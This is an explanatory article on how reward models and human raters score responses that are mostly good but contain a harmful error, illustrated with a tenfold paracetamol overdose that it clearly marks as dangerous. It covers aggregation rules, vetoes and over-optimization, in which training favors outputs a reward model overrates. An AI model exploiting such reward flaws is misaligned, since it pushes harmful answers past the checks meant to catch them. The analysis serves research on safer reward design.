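# How reward models score responses that are partly excellent and partly harmful

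## Reward models and responses of mixed quality

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for the response, usually a single number. Developers use these scores to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and to pick the best of several answers from a language model. A response can be clear, thorough and polite and still contain a false statement. A mixed response is one that is good in most respects but harmful or false in at least one, and a reward model has to score it on the same scale as every other response.

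Suppose the parent of a two-year-old with a fever asks a chatbot what to do. One reply, the full answer, explains what temperature counts as a fever, how to keep the child comfortable and drinking, and which warning signs call for a doctor at once. It also tells the parent to give 75 ml of infant paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US) up to four times a day. Another reply, the thin answer, says in three sentences to give 7.5 ml, to leave at least four hours between doses with no more than four in a day, and to ring a doctor if the child gets worse. It omits most of what a worried parent would want to know but contains no error.

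The thin answer has the dose right. The NHS's advice to parents, *Paracetamol for children (Calpol)*, sets the dose for children aged two to three at 7.5 ml of the infant liquid, which contains 120 mg of the drug in every 5 ml. The full answer has lost a decimal point, so each dose is 1,800 mg instead of 180 mg, or 150 mg per kilogram for a 12 kg child. With repeated doses, poisoning in children under six seems to begin above 75 mg per kilogram a day, according to *Paracetamol as a toxic substance for children*, and a second dose would take this child to four times that level. *Be Careful, Mom and Doc* (Hon and Leung, 2009) describes a real case of this mistake, in which a mother gave her five-month-old 15 ml instead of 1.5 ml, three times, because she had left the decimal point off the bottle's label. The infant's liver tests became abnormal and he needed an antidote, but he recovered.

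For the fever question, the answer with the wrong dose should clearly score lower, because the parent will act on the dose and good advice about fluids can't make up for the error. Other cases are less clear. A rich history essay with one wrong date is probably still worth more than a flawless paragraph. How a reward model scores either case depends on how its developers built it and on the judgments used to train it.

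### Learning a score from comparisons

The usual raw material is a set of comparisons. A person, or another model, looks at two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. To turn these choices into scores, developers rely on a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden positive strength p, and that A beats B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, sets out the step from there to a reward model. Writing each strength as e raised to a score r, and dividing through, gives

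P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)),

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), a curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores mean a 50% chance that A wins. A lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%.

Training then adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as likely as possible. For each pair, it lowers −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is about 0.13 when the chosen response leads by two points and about 2.13 when it trails by two. Because the formula depends only on the difference between the scores, adding ten to every score would not change any prediction. A score of 4 therefore means nothing by itself, and the scale has no natural point below which a response counts as unsafe.

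A training pair records which response won, but not why, and usually not by how much. If an annotator prefers the thin answer because of the dose in the other one, the reward model can learn what made the difference only from many other pairs. Lambert notes that Meta added a margin for strongly preferred responses when training its language model Llama 2, but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns. The reward model can still learn how serious a flaw is from how often it loses, if annotators reject dangerous doses almost every time but split over clumsy phrasing. But human preferences have many dimensions, and the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* says reward modeling leaves them "squashed into one number".

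The Bradley–Terry formula also doesn't specify an aggregation rule, meaning a rule that turns judgments of a response's parts or qualities into one score. The rule can be anything that fits the choices, and it can remain unwritten, as it does for many reward models.

### Classifiers, judges and rubrics

A classifier reward model is a language model with an added output layer that returns one number, the score. In the common design that Lambert describes, the layer computes the score from the model's internal state, a list of numbers, at the last token (roughly, the last word fragment) of the response. The score can reflect a detail such as the 75 ml only if that list encodes it. The score doesn't show which passages raised or lowered it.

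A judge is a language model that developers prompt or train to grade a response in text. When developers use its verdicts for training, it is also called a generative reward model. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes the prompted judge as the most common form. A judge can write out its reasons before its verdict, so a reader can check whether it considered the dose. How it weighs a response's strengths against its faults often remains vague. A well-known judge prompt that Lambert reproduces lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors to consider, but has no instruction for cases where depth favors one answer and accuracy the other.

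Rubric-based rewards make the weighing explicit. A rubric is a list of criteria, often with weights. A judge checks the response against each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) distinguishes the choice of criteria, which determines what the judge checks, from the choice of aggregation, which determines how much reward the combined verdicts produce. The default is to add or average the verdicts, as *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) observes, and weights only rescale each criterion's contribution to the total. If a fever rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, the full answer earns 90% of the reward when it fails only the criterion about the dose, while a thin answer that meets three criteria earns 30%.

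These designs overlap. A judge may use a rubric that another model has just written, and developers can train a classifier on a judge's verdicts.

### What a wrong ranking does

The simplest use of a score is best-of-n: sample n responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) stress in *RewardBench 2* that this leaves the language model's weights unchanged. If the reward model ranks the full answer first, one parent gets a dangerous dose, but the error doesn't change how the language model responds to the next prompt.

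Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used method, the language model writes a group of responses to the same prompt and the reward model scores each one. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *RightDiff*). Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

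Four replies to the fever question might receive rewards of 0.9 for the full answer, 0.6 for the thin answer, and 0.5 and 0.4 for the other two. The mean is 0.6, so the full answer gets an advantage of about +1.6, while the thin answer gets zero and contributes no push in either direction. If the wrong dose instead cuts the full answer's reward to 0, its advantage falls to about −1.65 and the thin answer's rises to about +1. The advantage normally applies to the whole response, so when the full answer's reward is 0.9, training makes the 75 ml dose more likely along with the sound advice around it. Separate rewards for sentences or marked passages are meant to ease this problem.

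Optimization also favors responses that a reward model overrates. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a language model has three possible outputs, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2% and true acceptability of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward, which mixes acceptability with an irrelevant feature, is 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64 respectively. It looks useful on everyday samples because it ranks the two common outputs correctly. But the worst output has the highest reward, so best-of-n returns it whenever it is sampled, which happens for 2% of single samples, 28% of batches of 16 and 87% of batches of 100. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes the same danger more generally, noting that a large n brings in atypical responses of a kind that the reward model's training covered poorly. Researchers call the wider pattern over-optimization.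 Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) explain in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that true quality rises for a while as optimization against an imperfect reward continues, then stalls or falls.

Not every scoring error does this kind of damage. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyzes policy gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, in a simplified mathematical setting. In that setting, an error is mostly harmless if the wrong reward is still below the average reward at the start of training, or if the language model hardly ever produces the output in question. An error does harm when a bad output gets a high reward and is likely enough to come up in training. Mixed responses can fit this description fairly well, since most of their text is the ordinary, competent prose that a language model already writes. The paper also proves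 that scoring a mediocre but common output too low can speed up learning, because it keeps the model from settling on that output. This gives some support to strict scoring, at least where the model can produce better answers.

### Compensation, vetoes and gates

In compensatory scoring, strengths can make up for a flaw. The term comes from multi-criteria decision theory, the study of choices that involve several standards at once. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) contrasts compensatory scoring with non-compensatory methods, in which poor performance on any critical dimension limits the overall result. Sums and averages are compensatory, so the full answer's notes on fluids and warning signs can offset the wrong dose.

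A veto, by contrast, caps the score or sets it to zero if one part is bad enough, whatever else the response contains. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* builds vetoes into a rubric with "failure clauses". Each clause gives zero points for a whole group of criteria if the response meets a certain condition, such as delaying urgent care. A heavy deduction can look similar, but a response can offset it with points from elsewhere unless the deduction exceeds all the points available.

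A gate is an explicit threshold test that a response must pass before its other merits count. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives a precise example. The judge scores each criterion from 0 to 1, and the rubric marks some criteria as essential. The reward is zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more are only partly satisfied. Otherwise, it is the ordinary weighted sum. If the correct dose is marked as essential, the full answer receives a reward of zero.

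Somebody has to design a gate, but a veto can also emerge from training. A classifier that developers fitted to the choices of people who always reject dangerous doses might come to behave as if it had a veto. Vetoes can be too strict. A veto on any factual error would rank the history essay with one wrong date below a page of platitudes. If a judge flags an error that isn't there, the response loses its whole score under a veto, but only the points for one criterion under a sum.

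### Missing a flaw and outweighing it

When a reward model prefers the full answer with its 75 ml dose, the wrong dose may have no effect on the score, or it may lower the score by less than the answer's other merits raise it. To find out which, we need to score the same answer with the dose corrected to 7.5 ml. The scores below are invented to show the pattern.

| Behavior of the reward model | Full answer, 7.5 ml | Full answer, 75 ml | Thin answer |
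|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the flaw | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Notices the flaw, but merits outweigh it | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Notices the flaw, and it sinks the answer | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

A reward model may fail to detect the flaw in the dangerous answer, or it may detect the flaw but give more weight to the answer's strengths. In both cases it scores the dangerous answer above the thin one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the scores imply that the dangerous answer would be preferred 82% of the time in the first case and 67% in the second. The two cases can be told apart only by comparing the dangerous answer's score with that of its corrected version, because the flaw lowers the score only if the model detects it.

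*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) inserts a false or harmful passage into one copy of a long response and a sound passage at the same place in another. Comparing the two copies tests only whether a reward model detects the flaw. A model with the scores in the table's middle row would pass this test, yet still score the full answer with the 75 ml figure above the thin answer. Comparing the flawed full answer with the thin one shows which the model scores higher overall. If the flawed answer wins, however, the comparison doesn't show whether the model missed the flaw or gave it too little weight.

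A judge can also detect a difference without recognizing its importance. Chen and colleagues separate finding the differences between two responses from deciding which of them should settle the preference. Their judge lists the differences, marks each as material or immaterial, and only then draws up criteria. A judge could detect that one answer has 75 where the other has 7.5 but mark the difference as an immaterial typo. The penalty would be small, and the scores alone wouldn't show whether the judge had underrated the danger or had recognized it but given more weight to the answer's other merits.

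Missing a harmful error and giving it too little weight are different problems that need different remedies. A gate that limits the reward when a dose is wrong has no effect if the judge marks an incorrect dose of 75 ml as correct. Fixing that requires a judge with better medical knowledge, or one that checks the dose against a reference. But even catching every wrong dose has little effect on the reward if dosage is one of thirty criteria whose scores are added together.

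## What sums, products, minimums and gates reward

Once a reward model has detected a flaw, the aggregation rule determines how much the flaw lowers the overall score. To compare the common rules, suppose a judge scores each response from 0 to 1 on ten criteria, one of which, such as a correct dose, is critical. Response A scores 0.95 on the nine ordinary criteria and 0.1 on the critical one, much like the full fever answer with its 75 ml dose. Response B scores 0.7 on all ten, so it is mediocre throughout but has no serious flaw. In the formulas, s1 to sn are the scores on n criteria and w1 to wn are the weights.

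| Rule | Formula | Response A | Response B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (all weights 1) | w1·s1 + … + wn·sn | 8.65 | 7.00 | A |
| Average | (s1 + … + sn) / n | 0.865 | 0.70 | A |
| Product | s1 × … × sn | 0.063 | 0.028 | A |
| Geometric mean | (s1 × … × sn)^(1/n) | 0.76 | 0.70 | A |
| Minimum | lowest of s1, …, sn | 0.10 | 0.70 | B |
| Gate at 0.5 | average if the critical score is at least 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.70 | B |

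A wins under the product because its critical score of 0.1 only divides its product by ten, while each of B's ten scores cuts B's product by 30%. That critical score would have to fall below about 0.045 for B to win. A product acts as a veto only when the bad score is zero or close to it, so a judge that gives plainly wrong claims 0.1 or 0.2 may never trigger it. The result also depends on the number of scores. With only two, as in OpenAI's product of helpfulness and safety, B would win by 0.49 to 0.095.

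The geometric mean is the nth root of the product, so it ranks A and B in the same order. *C-MORAL* (2026), which trains language models to improve molecules, uses the geometric mean instead of the average because it is a continuous approximation of the minimum. The approximation is much better with few criteria. The geometric mean of 0.95 and 0.1 is 0.31, but that of response A's ten scores is 0.76, even though the minimum is 0.1 in both cases. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a system for ranking lists of items, also uses a geometric mean to make low scores harder to offset, but it first raises any score below 0.0001 to 0.0001. With ten equal weights, a score of 0.0001 on one criterion still leaves 40% of the reward that a perfect score on that criterion would give.

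Giving the critical criterion extra weight can reverse the result. The average scores B higher once that criterion has more than 3.75 times the weight of each of the others. For the geometric mean, the threshold is only about 1.4 times.

The minimum depends only on the worst score, and some process reward models use it to score a whole solution from its steps. It treats all criteria alike, so designers don't need to list the critical ones, but A would score just as low if the 0.1 were for tone. A gate applies only to the criteria its designers choose. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) uses a smoothed geometric mean for its "bottom-line" criteria and a weighted average for the others.

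Gates also differ in the reward they give a failing response. In *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) score each reasoning step on seven qualities and gate on two of them, logic and factual support. If either score falls below 0.5, the step's reward is the lower of the two instead of zero. A failing step whose lower score is 0.3 therefore earns more than one whose lower score is 0.1, so training can still reward improvement among failing steps.

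### How length dilutes a flaw

Suppose a judge gives each sound sentence +1 and each dangerous sentence −5, then averages the scores. With one dangerous sentence, a five-sentence response averages −0.2, a six-sentence response averages 0, and a twenty-sentence response averages +0.7. Adding fifteen sound sentences to the five-sentence response makes its score positive, but the reader faces the same danger.

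Replacing the average with a total doesn't help, since the totals are −1 and +14. A fixed deduction would work as a veto only if it were set larger when longer responses are permitted. Taking the minimum gives −5 at any length.

Geometric means dilute flaws as well. If one sentence scores 0.1 and the rest score 1, the geometric mean is 0.63 for five sentences and 0.89 for twenty. Products have the opposite problem, because each slightly imperfect sentence lowers the result further. Twenty sentences that each score 0.98 have a product of 0.67, so products favor short responses even when nothing is seriously wrong.

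### What an improvement earns

Training also depends on how much the reward rises when one score improves slightly. Under a weighted sum, the rate of increase for criterion i is its weight wi, whatever the other scores are. Under a product, the rate is the product of all the other scores. Under a geometric mean G of n scores, the rate is G / (n × si), where si is the score for criterion i. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) derives this last rate for a reward built from word probabilities.

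For response A, the average rises at a rate of 0.1 as the score on any criterion increases. The product rises at 0.63 for the critical criterion and only 0.066 for each of the others, and the geometric mean at 0.76 and 0.08. Both of these rules rank A above B, but they also reward repairing A's critical flaw far more than an equal improvement on any other criterion. Under the minimum, only repairing that flaw raises the reward. The gate in the table gives no reward for raising the critical score from 0.1 to 0.4, then a large jump at 0.5.

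Improvements also differ in difficulty. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* points out that with equal weights, a correct decision about urgent care adds as much to the score as a reminder to stay hydrated, although the reminder is very easy for a language model and the decision is much harder. If a group of criteria counts only when all of them are met, meeting one raises the expected score by the group's weight multiplied by the probability that the rest are met. In a group of three, that is a quarter of the weight if the model meets each of the other two half the time, independently, and about 90% if it meets each of them 95% of the time.

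The paper measured these incentives before any training by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Under the summed rubric, naming a concrete item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9. Even a paraphrase changed the reward by about one point. An answer could therefore lose its most important advice, name one more item and still score higher than before. With the same criteria grouped, naming an item lowered the reward by 0.3 points, but deleting the key recommendation still lowered it by only 0.8. This may be because many of the untrained model's answers had already failed the relevant group, leaving little reward to remove.

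The weights in a rubric can also be misleading, because a criterion's real influence is its weight times its gain. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* defines gain as the criterion's average score when a response truly meets it minus its average score when the response doesn't. Suppose a judge gives advice about fluids 0.9 when it is present and 0.1 when it is missing, but gives a right dose 0.6 and a wrong one 0.5. With equal weights, fluids count eight times as much as the dose. Rescaling the scores to equalize the gains doesn't reliably fix this. With one judge, it reduced the share of groups ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because dividing by a small gain magnifies the judge's errors.

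### The cost of hard vetoes

GRPO learns from score differences between responses to the same prompt, so a group in which every response scores zero contributes nothing. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) calculates that if a language model passes an all-or-nothing test 10% of the time, the chance that eight responses all fail is 0.9 to the eighth power, or 43%. In that paper's question-rewriting task, 18% of groups scored all zeros under a pass-or-fail reward. Groups in which every response passes also contribute nothing. *PAPO* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with right-or-wrong rewards and found that the share of groups without a signal rose from about 40% to 69% as the model improved.

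Long rubrics make the problem worse. *RuACT* (2026) examined medical training with rubrics and found that in about 25% of cases, no response in the group met a given criterion. Three-quarters of the groups had at least one criterion that no response met and at least one that every response met. If every criterion describes something a response should do, a rule requiring all of them would have given zero to every response in at least those groups.

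Sums leave fewer ties. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) found that, in groups of eight responses, 5.8% of pairs had equal summed scores on medical prompts and 20.6% on science prompts. Summing pass-or-fail verdicts still discards useful distinctions between responses. When *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* replaced graded scores with pass-or-fail verdicts on one dataset, the share of groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75% to 31%, counting ties as errors.

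A judge's false alarms also do more damage under a veto. Suppose the judge has an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing a sound response on each criterion. If the criteria are averaged, a perfect response loses 5% of its score in expectation. If every criterion is a veto, it passes all of them only 60% of the time with ten criteria and 21% of the time with thirty. A veto on the dose alone would wrongly reject it 5% of the time. This is a strong reason to keep vetoes for a few criteria that are both critical and easy to check.

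Zhang and colleagues found that a model trained with their gated reward was about as accurate on new questions as one trained with plain GRPO. This was a weak test of gating because it used one small model and a single random seed. The researchers also added the gated part of the reward, which could reach at most 1, to a final-answer reward with a weight of 3. When a gate's output is added to other rewards, high scores on those rewards can make up for failing the gate, even if the gate itself is strict.

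Ties do less harm when a system only has to choose a response. In a second experiment, the same researchers limited when a judge could overrule the answer that most samples agreed on. For questions about retrieved documents, an alternative could replace the majority answer only if it appeared word for word in the documents and the majority answer didn't. With this rule, 17.3% of answers to 300 questions were exact matches, against 15.7% when the judge chose freely. The difference is only five questions, and the version with the rule could also use a separately derived answer, so the evidence is suggestive at most. The word-for-word check also rejects valid paraphrases, another instance of the false-alarm problem.

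### What a single learned score can express

Bradley–Terry training does not fix how a reward model combines the good and bad parts of a response, so a classifier reward model need not average them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states that a preference order over a finite set of options can be represented by numerical scores if any two options can be compared and the order contains no cycles. One such order ranks every safe response above every dangerous one and ranks the responses within each group by quality.

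When the other merits are bounded, a large enough penalty for danger, or an equal bonus for safety, ranks every safe response above every dangerous one. If quality runs from 0 to 100, adding 101 points to every safe response puts the worst safe response at 101 and the best dangerous one at 100. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (Razzaq, Theurkauf and colleagues, 2026), a paper on planning robot movements, gives the general version for whole-number costs, in which each priority gets a weight large enough to outweigh all the lower ones together.

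Learning such a penalty from annotators' choices is harder. Suppose annotators prefer an excellent clean response to a mediocre clean one 95% of the time, which is a gap of about 2.9 points under the Bradley–Terry formula. For the mediocre clean response to beat an excellent dangerous one equally often, the penalty for danger must be twice that gap. Annotators would then prefer the excellent clean response to its dangerous copy 361 times out of 362. If they overlook the danger in 10% of those comparisons and pick at random, they choose the clean copy only 95% of the time. The fitted penalty then only cancels the advantage in quality, and the excellent dangerous response ties with the mediocre clean one.

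If quality has no upper limit, enough of it can outweigh any fixed penalty for harm. Lexicographic priority avoids this by always ranking the safer response higher and using quality only to break ties. But the economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no real-valued score can represent such an order when safety and quality both vary continuously.

Dean gives a short proof in *Utility Maximization 2*. If such a score existed, a low-quality and a high-quality response at the same safety level would get different scores, with an interval between them. The intervals for different safety levels couldn't overlap, because even the low-quality response at the safer level must beat the high-quality one at the less safe level. Every interval contains at least one fraction, so each safety level would have a fraction of its own. But safety levels are real numbers, and there are more real numbers than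 fractions, so the score can't exist.

Reinforcement learning adds a further restriction because it maximizes expected reward, which weights outcomes by their probability. Under the continuity axiom in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility, if C is better than B and B is better than A, some gamble between C and A must be exactly as good as B. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, call this the break-even point and list the axiom among the conditions that goals must meet for maximizing a single reward to capture them.

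Under an absolute veto, no gain in quality can offset a harm. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) expresses this as an axiom called Safety First, under which any chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, is worse than every gamble among safe outcomes. The paper builds on Melvin Hausner's 1954 theorem that without continuity, preferences that meet the other axioms need a list of numbers compared in order. Two numbers are enough when there is one unsafe outcome. The first tracks the probability of safety, and the second tracks the expected quality.

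A penalty can therefore ensure that a safe response always outscores a dangerous one, but in training, higher scores on other responses can still outweigh it. If safe responses score between 0 and 1 and dangerous ones score −100, no dangerous response can beat a safe one. But a language model whose answers score 0.8, except for one in a thousand that is dangerous, has an expected reward of about 0.70, which is higher than the 0.6 of a model that is always safe but less useful. Their expected rewards would be equal if the first model gave about one dangerous answer in 500.

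Developers may not want to give safety absolute priority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that many people say they would accept no risk of death for $10, yet would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that lexicographic objectives suit only cases where goals can't be traded off, which may be less common in practice. Razzaq and colleagues describe a practical problem with strict priority in robots. Exact ties almost never occur on a continuous scale, so the lower priorities almost never affect the choice. If a judge gave two responses safety scores of 0.981 and 0.980, the first would win however much better the second was in quality. Razzaq and colleagues' planner avoids this by treating scores within a set tolerance as equal. For most mixed responses, a large but finite penalty for harm seems more sensible than strict priority, provided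 the penalty is large enough for the harm in question.

### Making a sum behave like an AND

Changing the weights can't always make a sum favor balanced responses. For example, three responses might score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on helpfulness and safety. With any weights that add up to 1, the balanced response gets 0.45 and at least one of the lopsided responses gets 0.5 or more. The geometric mean gives both lopsided responses 0 and the balanced one 0.45.

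Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, keep the sum but transform each reward r before adding it:

u = log sigmoid(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. They need a reference because Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero, and their level can shift from prompt to prompt. For harmlessness, the reference could be a stock reply such as "I can't answer that". Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the sigmoid is the probability that a person would prefer the response to the reference, and the researchers treat this as the probability that the response is good. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities. If judgments of the separate qualities are independent for a given response, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good in every respect, a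 logical AND.

The transform limits how much a strength can make up for a weakness. Far below the reference, losing one point of the original reward lowers the transformed reward by nearly one point. Above the reference, the transformed reward levels off and never exceeds zero. A response whose helpfulness matches the reference can therefore gain at most 0.69 points by becoming more helpful.

The paper compares two responses. One has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two qualities, and the other has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw Bradley–Terry rewards have the same sum, so the second response's 9-point advantage on one quality fully offsets its 45-point deficit on the other. The products of the chances are 0.81 and about 0.45, a ratio of 1.8, so the transformed sum favors the balanced response.

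Wang and colleagues tested the method on a small PaLM 2 model with separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. A response counted as a success if it scored above the starting model's median on both. The transformed sum did better than the best of nine weightings of the raw rewards, both in reinforcement learning and in best-of-n with up to 191 samples. The best-of-n result is more relevant here because the researchers saw little over-optimization there and attribute the gain mainly to the AND effect. However, the model used to judge success was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may make the same errors.

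The method is still a product, so it has the same limits as other products. If the ten scores of responses A and B were probabilities of being good, the transformed sum would still rank A above B.

### Telling averaging and vetoes apart

A corrected copy of response A, with 0.95 on all ten criteria, scores higher than A under every rule in the table: 0.95 to 0.865 under the average, 0.60 to 0.063 under the product and 0.95 to 0.1 under the minimum. As with the two copies of the fever answer, comparing them tests only whether the reward model detects the flaw. The rules do disagree about whether A, an excellent response with a flaw, should score higher than B, a mediocre response without one.

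A good test scores all three responses, because the corrected copy should also beat B. If it doesn't, the reward model may be favoring B for its style or shorter length, and B's win over A would be weak evidence that the model penalized the flaw.

Testers still can't tell from a single trio how steep the penalty is. Suppose they keep A's critical score at 0.1 and raise its nine other scores together from 0.7 to 1, while B stays at 0.7. A overtakes B under the average when its other scores reach about 0.77, and under the product and the geometric mean when they reach about 0.87. It never overtakes B under the minimum or the gate. Testers can't set a learned reward model's scores directly, but they can place the same wrong dose in a series of otherwise increasingly good answers and see whether any of them scores higher than the plain, correct one.

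## Human ratings of mixed responses and the scores learned from them

A reward model learns how to weigh the good and bad parts of a response from the ratings or choices that developers train it on. If annotators overlook a wrong dose, or notice it and forgive it because the rest of the answer is good, the reward model is unlikely to learn to penalize such errors more heavily than they did.

### Scales that grade a mixture

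For NVIDIA's public dataset *HelpSteer* (2023), annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. On the correctness scale, a response with "a mix of correct and incorrect information" gets a 2. A 3 allows a small amount of missing information but nothing misleading, and a 4 requires a complete answer without errors.

Read literally, these rules limit a response with even one false statement to a 2 for correctness, however good the rest is. The limit doesn't depend on how serious the error is, so the fever answer with the 75 ml dose and the history essay with one wrong date would both get a 2. The scale also treats omissions as a lack of correctness, so an annotator who thinks the thin fever answer leaves out too much could give it a 2 as well.

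The helpfulness scale has no such cap. It measures how well the response meets the user's needs, and its description includes nothing about false information, so an annotator could rate the dangerous answer 2 for correctness and 3 for helpfulness.

In practice, ratings of correctness and helpfulness rarely diverge. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) collected ratings from at least three annotators for each of about 21,000 responses. Correctness correlated with helpfulness at 0.94, up from 0.85 in the original dataset, while verbosity correlated with helpfulness at only 0.06. The researchers think correctness mattered more because almost all the newer responses were coherent, so the overall rating depended on factual accuracy.

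The correlation suggests that careful annotators mark a response down for being wrong, but it probably overstates the effect. Annotators also gave low correctness ratings to responses that were incomplete or missed the task, and the same people gave both ratings. They did not rate harm. The guidelines told them to flag unsafe content, so a dangerous dose would lower the ratings only as an ordinary mistake.

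### Errors that raters miss and errors they forgive

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers check 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten types of error. A separate group rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the overall rating.

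Refusing a reasonable request lowered ratings the most, and factual errors lowered them much less. Harmful content appeared in fewer than 1% of the outputs, too few to estimate its effect on ratings. People who had just checked the outputs for errors gave overall ratings that followed those errors more closely, which is another reason to discount the 0.94 correlation in HelpSteer2.

The small penalty for factual errors could mean that raters forgave the errors or never noticed them. A follow-up experiment suggests that many went unnoticed. In it, the researchers used hidden instructions to make the language models sound more cautious or more assertive, and checked a subset of the outputs themselves.

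| Tone of the output | Crowdworkers marked a factual error | Researchers marked a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers missed most of the errors despite instructions to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. They did worst on assertive outputs, where errors were most common. Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality ratings. The confident tone of an answer that recommends 75 ml could both hide the error and raise the answer's rating.

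In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) tested a long answer with errors, a long correct answer and a short correct answer, which is close to the trio needed to tell averaging from a veto. GPT-4 wrote several versions of answers to 40 general questions, and the researchers edited them by hand where necessary. The raters were 377 crowdworkers, who compared pairs of answers, and 20 better-educated annotators, whom the researchers call experts, who judged a sample of 200 comparisons. The results are Elo ratings, a chess scale on which a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of about 64%.

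| Version | Approximate length | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor error | 100 words | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several minor errors | 100 words | 1032 | 1024 |
| Several major errors | 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct but short | 50 words | 970 | 1029 |

Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its score among the crowdworkers by 121 points, while adding several major errors lowered it by only 66. Their ratings imply that they would prefer the long answer with major errors to the short correct one 58% of the time. Among the experts, the major errors lowered the score by 270 points and halving the length lowered it by 133, so they would prefer the long flawed answer only 31% of the time.

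The experts still let length make up for smaller errors. They rated long answers with several minor errors about the same as short correct ones, and a long answer with one minor error would beat a short correct one about 65% of the time. This looks like compensatory scoring with a large penalty for serious errors. However, the experts' ratings are imprecise because there were only 200 comparisons.

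The crowdworkers seem to have missed errors more often than they noticed and forgave them. When Wu and Aji asked them to judge accuracy alone, short answers with several major errors scored 955 and short correct answers scored 963. The experts were better at finding errors but still missed some, and although they had master's degrees, they weren't necessarily specialists in the subjects.

The study's "minor" category is a poor guide to harm. It consists mainly of invented names and wrong numbers, so a tenfold overdose might count as minor. The major errors included advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress, which a parent might find easier to reject than advice to give 75 ml of paracetamol.

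Both studies date from 2023 and used responses from models that are now old, so the studies' figures shouldn't be applied directly to current annotation. Newer models write more fluently and make fewer obvious mistakes, which may make the remaining errors even harder for non-specialists to spot.

### Labels that answer different questions

Annotators can also disagree because developers asked them different questions. Anthropic collected a widely used set of comparisons for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). *Constitutional AI* (2022) explains that crowdworkers picked either the more helpful response or the more harmless one, depending on the task. Anthropic collected the two kinds of comparisons separately but trained some models on both together. *Safe RLHF* (2023) collected separate rankings of helpfulness and harmlessness,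 which suit training separate models.

A reward model trained on the pooled labels is given the prompt and the responses, but not the question that the annotator was answering. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. They prove that Bradley–Terry training then ranks responses by Borda count, a rule from voting theory that scores each response by its average probability of being preferred to the other responses.

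The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores make each response's predicted number of wins match its actual number. A response with more predicted wins must have a higher score, so responses that win more often get higher scores. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a model that can give each response any score, so real reward models follow this rule only approximately.

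Suppose there are four replies to the fever question. Annotators who judge helpfulness consider only how much useful material each reply seems to contain. Annotators who judge harmlessness always reject the reply with the 75 ml dose and choose at random among the three safe replies.

| Reply | Wins on helpfulness | Wins on harmlessness | Borda count with equal numbers of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
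| Full answer, 75 ml | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Thin answer, 7.5 ml | 67% | 67% | 0.67 |
| Vague but safe answer | 33% | 67% | 0.50 |
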